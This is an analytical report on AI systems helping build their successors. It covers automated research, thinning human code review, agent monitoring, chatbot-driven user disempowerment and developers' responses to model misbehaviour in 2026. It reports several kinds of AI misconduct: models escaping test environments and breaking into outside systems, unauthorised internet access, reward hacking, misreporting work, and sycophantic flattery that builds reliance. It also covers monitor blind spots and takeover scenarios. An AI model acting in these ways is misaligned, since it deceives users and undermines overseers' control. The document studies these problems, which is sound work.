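AI companies now use their models to help build the models that will replace them, so a fault in one could carry over to the next. A faulty trading program can lose its owner a fortune, but it doesn't help build its successor. Research is therefore probably the most important work that anyone delegates to AI today. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people lose their best chance to keep control when they let Agent-4 design Agent-5.

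The end point of this trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that it had not reached this point and that perhaps no one ever would. If someone did, aligned models might discover better ways to align their successors. But the rare misalignment in today's models might also compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lost control. Anthropic admitted that people might lack the tools to tell which was happening.

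### How much of the work the models do

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged, or added to the shared code that its products and research depend on. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also claimed 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because the company can't trace every line and other software generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. Counting lines also gives a routine web page label the same weight as an instruction that changes how a model learns.

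Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes a second measure, an index of how closely people direct the work, which Anthropic published in September 2026. It uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without any person. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

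Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. It used its own Claude models to rate how much Claude had done. A modest bias in those ratings wouldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but outsiders can't yet check the exact number.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

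OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents succeed on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore still fail, or need help, on most of the longer tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain the whole improvement. The results also vary widely by type of work:

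| Type of task at OpenAI | Success rate of agents working alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

The agents do best at monitoring, a form of checking. OpenAI lists catching unsafe or misaligned behaviour during training as a step of research, so some of this monitoring may be oversight of new models, though much of it is probably watching for crashes.

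### Doing the work and holding the authority

A junior scientist can run every experiment in a laboratory without having authority over it, as long as someone else chooses the questions, checks the results and can end the project. Claude could likewise lead 26% of Anthropic's research while people still made all the important decisions.

People at both companies still choose the goals. OpenAI says its staff set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a very small part of what OpenAI's agents write. Its researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September.

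This had begun to change by the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. Some researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in safety monitoring and the later stages of training still credited people with every idea they named. Infobae also quotes a researcher who had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

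Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an open-ended investigation. Claude saw the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025, and 64% for the best in April 2026. Choosing cases where the researcher had made a mistake favoured Claude. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. A company that let Claude choose every next step would therefore often lose good decisions, although Claude might be useful as a second opinion.

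In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so they kept some authority over the work, while the agents designed every experiment. The score measured how much of the gap a team closed between the stronger model's result with weak supervision and its result with correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

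The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. This is a mild form of the problem with proxies that Christiano described. The agents became very good at raising the score, and people learned that the score was an imperfect guide only by trying the method elsewhere. If the agents had also designed that second test, Anthropic would have had less reason to trust it.

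People can also still stop the work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training while it tightened its controls. At that point it still controlled its research in practice, not just on paper, at least enough to pause some of it for a few weeks.

### Why people review less of the code

People's role as reviewers is their least secure, because checking takes up a larger share of their time as other work gets faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project takes ten days, with five spent writing the code, two reviewing it and three deciding what to try. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half days, and review grows from a fifth of the time to more than a third. Writing the code even faster could save only another half a day, while handing the review to AI could save up to two days,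 so human review becomes the obvious thing to cut.

In computer science, Amdahl's law states that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts determine the pace. Anthropic wrote that its human code review had already become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes there before anyone can merge them.

Coding agents have spread well beyond the AI laboratories. According to Anthropic, people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The most detailed evidence about code review comes from a company that sells customer-support software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer merged.

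The average developer went from 21 changes a month to 44. The announcement had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use. After allowing for trends that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5, though the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start. The typical change became larger, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

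Meanwhile, the total number of changes roughly tripled and the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of code changes | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

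The shares understate the growth in unreviewed changes, because the total number of changes was growing too. For every 100 changes in early 2025, about 11 went without human review. By April 2026, there were about 310 changes for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of them went without human review, a ninefold increase. Reviewers were doing more than before, with the number of changes that received a written comment rising from about 39 to 65, but they did not keep up with the growth in changes.

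The company measured its success by merged changes, so this shift didn't appear in its main figure. It kept pace mostly by moving review to AI tools, and late in the study it began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Human review also became thinner. The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment as before. This is close to unexamined delegation, because people read a shrinking share of the code even though the AI tools hid nothing and anyone could have read it.

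The code did not become obviously worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and an AI-written change was no more likely than usual to need a quick repair. But He and colleagues had no data on defects, outages or how hard the code would be to maintain, and their measures might miss a slow decline. They also warn that the company is a favourable case, with generous AI budgets and many new projects. AI laboratories have even better access to the tools, so the same pressure on reviewers may be stronger there.

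### When Claude checks Claude

At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, reviews it and judges whether Claude Code succeeded in a session. The company estimated that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that caused past incidents on its website. This supports adding an AI reviewer, but it is weak evidence for removing the human one. If the model that writes the code has a blind spot, a reviewer built from the same model may have it too.

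The number of agents also limits how much of their work people can watch. About 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August. A monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions the agents made that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people.

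People therefore looked at about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts through this channel. That could be sensible if the automated filters are good at picking the worst cases, but the 50 transcripts won't reveal a type of misbehaviour that the filters miss altogether. Engineers also supervise their own agents, but Anthropic hasn't published how much of the agents' work those engineers read.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track both how much of their AI research is done by AI and whether oversight keeps up with the pace of that research. So far, the companies have published more about AI's share of the research than about oversight. He and colleagues suggest steps such as setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and keeping track of code that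 people no longer read.

### How much faster the research goes

Companies presumably gain something from delegating on this scale, but the size of the gain is disputed. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

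Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had criticised the company's earlier use of staff surveys to estimate the speedup, because people find it hard to judge such gains accurately (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

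METR then studied Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, with access to internal data and staff. Its main result, reported in Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research and found that growth in computing power did not explain it.

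If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. That is compatible with the company's August statement, although the comparisons differ because Anthropic's researchers already used some AI in the earlier period. METR also found that the models mainly assist researchers and that AI's independent contributions might soon matter more.

METR pointed out that the index behind this estimate relies on tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removal in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details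 were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the company's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% faster, at a company where each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day in October.

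Faster research could also lead to further speedups, because better models speed up the work that produces the next ones. Suppose that a 10% gain in speed leads to models that add another 5%, which lead to another 2.5%, and so on. The gains would level off at a total of about 20%. If each gain instead produced another at least as large, the pace would keep rising until something else limited it, such as the supply of computing power. An average for the past year can't show which of these is happening. METR warned that progress could be faster than it estimated if companies automate more of their research.

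METR's review of the Risk Report also argues that research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it. People would then have less time to examine each model before it began helping with the next. A company that halved the time between models would have to check each one twice as fast to maintain its standards, even as the models became more complex.

### Why the companies go on

OpenAI's stated reasons for automating research are that it could make advanced AI cheaper and help solve alignment, since an automated researcher can also work on safety. It also wrote that nobody there yet knows how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the growing dangers over the same September weekend and called for companies to slow down voluntarily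 and for mandatory safety rules.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for not stopping alone. It thought a slowdown that allowed more time to deal with AI's effects would probably be good, but that a pause by one company would mainly change which company led. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* reason the same way when each would stop only if its rivals did. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, while METR was collecting the evidence that Anthropic was speeding up.

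Saving money seems to be a weaker motive for now. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000. The company pays less than that to run its own models, but it is clearly spending the money to work faster. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per merged change rose more than tenfold in nine months.

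Giving up the agents would now be a substantial loss. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would sacrifice to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's members in one question and 30% of its computing power in another. In a separate poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. These choices were hypothetical, and staff might choose differently if they were real. A company that wanted more control could also review more of the agents' work without giving them up. But the answers suggest that a manager who proposed going without the agents for long would meet strong resistance.

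Some of the human alternatives are also declining. Several OpenAI teams that used to hold office hours to help researchers with failed experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee reported writing no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks, but they describe the kind of lost practice that could leave people with only nominal control.

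The evidence so far suggests that choosing research goals is still a case of supervised use at these companies. Code review looks more like the early stage of unexamined delegation, though the evidence for this is much stronger at the customer-support company than at the laboratories. Both laboratories also practise some open delegation, since they know that their models sometimes misbehave and give them more work anyway. So far they have mostly handed over work rather than authority. But a misaligned model that wrote and checked most of its successor's code could influence that successor a great deal without having authority over anything.

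Outside evaluators could help establish how much control people still have. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own employees'. The evaluators could plant faults in some of Claude's proposed changes and count how many the human reviewers catch.

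## People who let a chatbot decide for them

AI companies hand work to their models partly because their rivals do the same. Someone who asks a chatbot how to answer an ex-partner faces no such competition. If people let chatbots make these decisions anyway, they could hand authority to AI just because it is convenient.

### What people asked Claude to decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for cases of people letting the chatbot decide for them. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

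To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations and saw only summaries. A small Claude model discarded conversations that had little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. A larger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe" and described what had happened. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. In a test, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one step of a human's. That is a loose standard, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one step of every rating except "severe".

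Under the study's definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The study's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into putting jobs first when they care more about wildlife, or draft them a public comment that doesn't express their view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, since a driver with GPS doesn't need to navigate by the stars.

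A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm.

| Kind of potential | What happens | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude supports a false or unfounded belief | Claude confirms that relatives and government agencies are conspiring against the user |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and tells the user to leave |
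| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions to Claude | Claude writes every message to a love interest and says when to send it |

Of the three severe kinds, reality distortion potential was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 cases daily. The other two each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for some 40% of all use.

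Users mostly asked the chatbot to decide for them, with questions like "am I wrong" or "what should I say", and they seldom argued with the answer. In 0.018% of conversations, there were signs that people had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had written and regretting it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." In another 0.048%, users had adopted a distorted belief, and most of them still held it. Both figures are probably too low, because people don't always come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

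The romantic scripts are a clear case of people handing over a decision without examining it, since users could read every word before sending it. The distorted beliefs are a weaker example, because Claude helped create them. Flattery seems a more likely cause than any plan, since Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought.

### Why users rate it highly

Sharma and colleagues studied change over the previous year using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

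The rise came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. People also talked to Claude more about personal matters, but the share rose within those topics too. Better models may also make fewer obvious mistakes, which would give users less reason to complain about failed tasks and make personal conversations a larger part of what they rate. The data aren't enough to separate these causes.

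Users rated all three kinds of conversation with disempowerment potential more positively than average. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. They were well below average only when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. Approval ratings can therefore stay high while users are being harmed, as long as they don't notice the harm.

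This matters because companies use such preferences in training. They often build a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like, and reward the assistant for scoring well on it. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations that invited disempowering answers. Choosing the answer the model scored highest, from as many as 32, barely changed how often the answers were disempowering. Training of this kind may therefore do little to create the problem, but it won't remove it either.

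### From single users to whole institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* is about institutions that stop serving people because they no longer need them. Sharma and colleagues expect teams of people and AI to displace people working alone before AI displaces everyone, and they use this stage to connect the paper to their own findings. If journalists let a chatbot choose the angle of each article, and their newspapers outsold those written without AI, more and more of what the public reads would express values that no journalist holds.

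Sharma and colleagues' data don't test this argument. They studied one conversation at a time and did not measure what people produced at work or whether it sold. The potential for disempowerment was lowest in software development, where the work often has commercial value, and highest in relationships, where teams don't compete for customers. They accept that gradual disempowerment could happen without the kind of harm they measured. For example, a translator who sees her situation clearly and acts on her own values can still lose her job and her influence to a machine.

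### An adviser that can only talk

The freedom to overrule a system can make people more willing to rely on it, as Normann and colleagues found in their pricing game, so being able to ignore advice may not make it safer than delegation. People may also follow advice that does them little good. In a randomised trial cited by Sharma and colleagues, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but gained no lasting improvement in well-being.

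Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out what the freedom to ignore advice is worth over a long relationship. In his model, an AI adviser can only send messages to one person. In each round the person follows the advice with probability *ε*, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

new *ε* = (1 − *δ*) × *ε* + *η* × (1 − *ε*)

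Here *η* is how strongly the message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman gives the example of a driver who gets directions that are usually right, stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way alone.

The adviser earns the user's approval, and the model assumes that people who rely on it more approve of the same answer more, because they question it less. In each round the adviser can give its most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that flatters the user and builds reliance. Flattery costs an amount of approval *c* now. Every unit of reliance it adds earns *α* in each later round, less whatever fades. If *γ* is the value of the next round relative to the present one, building reliance pays when

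*γ* > *c* / (*α* × *η* + *c* × (1 − *δ*))

For example, let *c* and *η* both be 0.1, let *α* be 1, and suppose that reliance never fades. The first flattering message lowers the adviser's reward by 0.1 and raises reliance from zero to 10%, which adds 0.1 to the reward in every later round. If *γ* is 0.45, those later gains are worth about 0.08 today, so the adviser sticks to helpful answers. If *γ* is 0.9, they are worth 0.9, so it flatters the user. Each further flattering message adds less, because the user has less independence left to lose, and at some point the adviser stops flattering.

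| Value of the next round relative to this one | Flattering messages before the adviser stops | Share of advice the user then follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 2 | 19% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 34% |
| 0.90 | 21 | 89% |
| 0.99 | 44 | 99% |

In Oberman's example, a person left alone would always choose a hard task they value, but the adviser recommends an easier one. When the person relies on the adviser 89% of the time, they do the valued task in only 11% of rounds, although they still care about it just as much.

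His main result is that some safety checks fail because they don't limit how much reliance grows. For example, a rule might say that no single message may change a person's behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. Every message passes, because none could exceed that limit, while reliance rises. Checking at launch that users hardly rely on the adviser fails for the same reason.

Limits that the conversation can't change work better. A fixed cap on reliance restricts how much control the person can lose in future, and resetting the adviser's influence often enough removes its incentive to flatter. If flattery builds reliance ten times more slowly than in the table and *γ* is 0.95, the adviser's best strategy includes no flattery in sessions of 15 rounds but some in sessions of 16. Neither limit undoes the effects of past advice, such as a divorce on a chatbot's advice, and both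 make an assistant less useful.

Several assumptions make the model more pessimistic than reality. In the model, reliance depends only on how the adviser's messages cultivate it, not on the quality of the advice, but people often stop listening after bad advice. The person in the model also either follows the advice or ignores it, whereas a real driver might infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The proof that more reliance always means less control also assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, which is realistic for a chatbot. However, the model is too optimistic in leaving out changes in what people want and the decline of their own skills.

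The ratings of Claude fit the assumption that reliance raises approval. But they compare different conversations, so they can't show that one person's ratings rise as that person becomes more dependent. They also provide no evidence that Claude plans ahead in this way. A company could get a similar result without a planning AI by keeping whichever version of an assistant had the most users still active after six months.

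### Whether doctors lose the skill

Taking a decision back is harder for someone who can no longer make it well. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using software in late 2021 to point out possible growths. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

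The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this fall as 6%, meaning six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

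Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not, so something else may have changed at the same time. Later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The difference remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025) that the doctors may have been busier, since the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 (including those with AI). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

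*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no clear loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

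| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the software was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that interval, so the Norwegian result makes a fall that large unlikely. A smaller fall is possible, and the two studies counted different growths. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

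The Norwegian doctors worked without the software for the whole last phase, so any lost skill had time to return, while the Polish doctors kept switching back and forth. In both studies, doctors used the software as a second check for a matter of months and still held the instrument themselves. Someone who has let a chatbot settle their quarrels for ten years might have lost more skill. But institutions can drop a tool that doesn't help. Zhou's own hospital tried such software for three months, found no significant benefit and stopped using it.

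### Whether personal reliance is political power

A critic could accept all of this and still deny that it bears on AI takeover. If a million people let Claude write their love letters, Claude gains no vote, no budget and no authority over anyone. Each of them can also stop tomorrow without losing to a competitor, while a company that drops its AI managers might lose to one.

The objection is right about most of the conversations in *Who's in Charge?*. Private reliance can add up, but the combined effect may be small. Suppose that 5% of voters in a referendum adopt a chatbot's view, and that this splits them 60 to 40 instead of evenly. The favoured side's share of the total vote rises by half a percentage point, which matters only in a very close vote. The effect would be much larger if many more people relied on the same system and it leaned strongly one way.

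Relying on a chatbot gives it political power more directly when the user holds office. Sharma and colleagues mention an analysis suggesting that British members of parliament use chatbots to help write their speeches. A member who reads out a speech without having thought about it has done much the same as the user with the romantic script, except that the speech may affect a law.

Albania went further, at least in name, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement in September 2025. Diella was already a virtual assistant that helped citizens obtain documents online. Rama promised that it would free government tenders from corruption. But the president's decree gave the system no powers of its own and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move to Diella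 step by step.

When Diella was appointed, it received a title, but legal authority stayed with an elected politician. Rama's stated reason was distrust of officials, rather than convenience or competition. The result could still be the same if officials came to sign whatever the system recommended. Diella would then control public contracts in practice, and Rama only in name. Whoever wrote its instructions or chose its data would also have a good deal of power, so the main beneficiary might be a person rather than the AI.

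Oberman says that his results cover a single relationship between a person and an adviser, and he makes no claim about politics. He does point out a difficulty with extending them. A cap on reliance works only if the adviser can't influence it, but the people in the institution that sets the cap use AI advisers themselves.

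## What developers did in 2026 after finding misbehaviour

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers. This gave both companies good reason to distrust the models, which someone who lets a chatbot write their messages usually doesn't have. Their response is the nearest thing so far to a test of open delegation.

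### What the pessimists expected

In a 2024 post, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagined a company whose AI systems already do most of its research. Staff catch one of them trying to escape by copying itself to an outside server, and the attempt has no innocent explanation. Shlegeris wasn't sure that everyone would then agree to switch the model off, though safety researchers often assume so. He expected some colleagues to reply that a less careful competitor would soon catch up, or that one bad act among a vast amount of useful work proved little. He feared that the company would keep the model running.

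In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Ihor Kendiukhov (2026) says he thinks most stories of takeover by artificial superintelligence (ASI) make the AI extremely cunning because they assume that people would defend themselves competently. In his scenario, the AI systems are only slightly better than people, and their goals are obviously bad. Human sympathisers help them develop a dangerous virus, partly in public. The people who care have no power, and the people with power are busy, have accepted assurances that the worry is overblown, or are helping. Kendiukhov thinks an AI is much more likely to find people eager to help, because it is exciting or profitable, than to need to trick them. He also imagines officials ordering a company to switch off safety measures that slow it down, and companies rejecting alignment techniques that add 2% to their costs.

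His evidence is a list of real blunders. At OpenAI, a coding mistake once reversed a training signal, so a model learned to write the most sexually explicit text it could, and the team found out only after training had finished. A director of alignment at Meta had to run to her computer to stop an AI agent from deleting her email. In neither case did anyone knowingly keep using a misbehaving system, so both are better evidence of carelessness than of open delegation.

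One reader of the essay argued that incompetent AI would probably cause disasters large enough to disrupt chip factories or research laboratories, and so halt AI development, before it could kill everyone. Another hoped for a near miss that would frighten organisations into being careful. Kendiukhov shared that hope and thought most futures in which people survive include such a near miss.

Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), he describes a scenario in which AI agents regularly deceive their developers and try to disable their restrictions, but get caught or do limited damage. The developers keep using them because the benefits clearly exceed the harm, and their safeguards always seem good enough for the next, stronger model. When asked why, they say the agents are "really good at coding". Hobbhahn thought it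 extremely unlikely that any company would pause voluntarily.

### OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the halted work piece by piece to decide what could resume. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the models it was preparing for release. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind for longer, while smaller runs continued.

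On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, could attack well-protected systems without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready. OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily.

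Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra did have this ability and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August. Its case for release included a test modelled on the break-in, which measured whether a model facing very hard tasks would try to compromise the systems around it instead. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests, which OpenAI ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never tried, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

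Later in September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet without authorisation. The company again stopped training its most capable models, and this time it also stopped using them internally. It set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

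Around the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. The second fault suggests that the model sometimes gave users a false account of its work, which would be deception in the broad sense, whether or not the model intended it. Because OpenAI cited both faults together, outsiders can't tell whether it would also have held back a model that exceeded its authority and admitted it. The decision is therefore poor evidence of how a developer would treat misalignment that wasn't hidden.

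The pause did not cover all of OpenAI's products. According to its list of releases, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, both within the 11 days. On 17 November, within four months of the break-in, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for the shelved update. This was its first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). That made it better suited than any earlier model to taking over the work of OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI responded to the rating with more monitoring and stricter filters.

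OpenAI also responded by giving AI a larger part in security. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models". People still have a say. Under its new rules, staff are supposed to stop the activity that set off a serious alarm unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The board in the Production Web never had such a default. But the rule protects OpenAI only if the alarm goes off, and AI systems determine when it does.

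### Anthropic's narrower pauses

Anthropic had been correcting its models for months before the break-in came to light. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had learned to collect rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, for about a month, and found problems in more than a tenth of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring and stopped work on most new features.

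OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to investigate its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by an outside partner. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In all these cases, the testers had switched off the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with cyberattacks.

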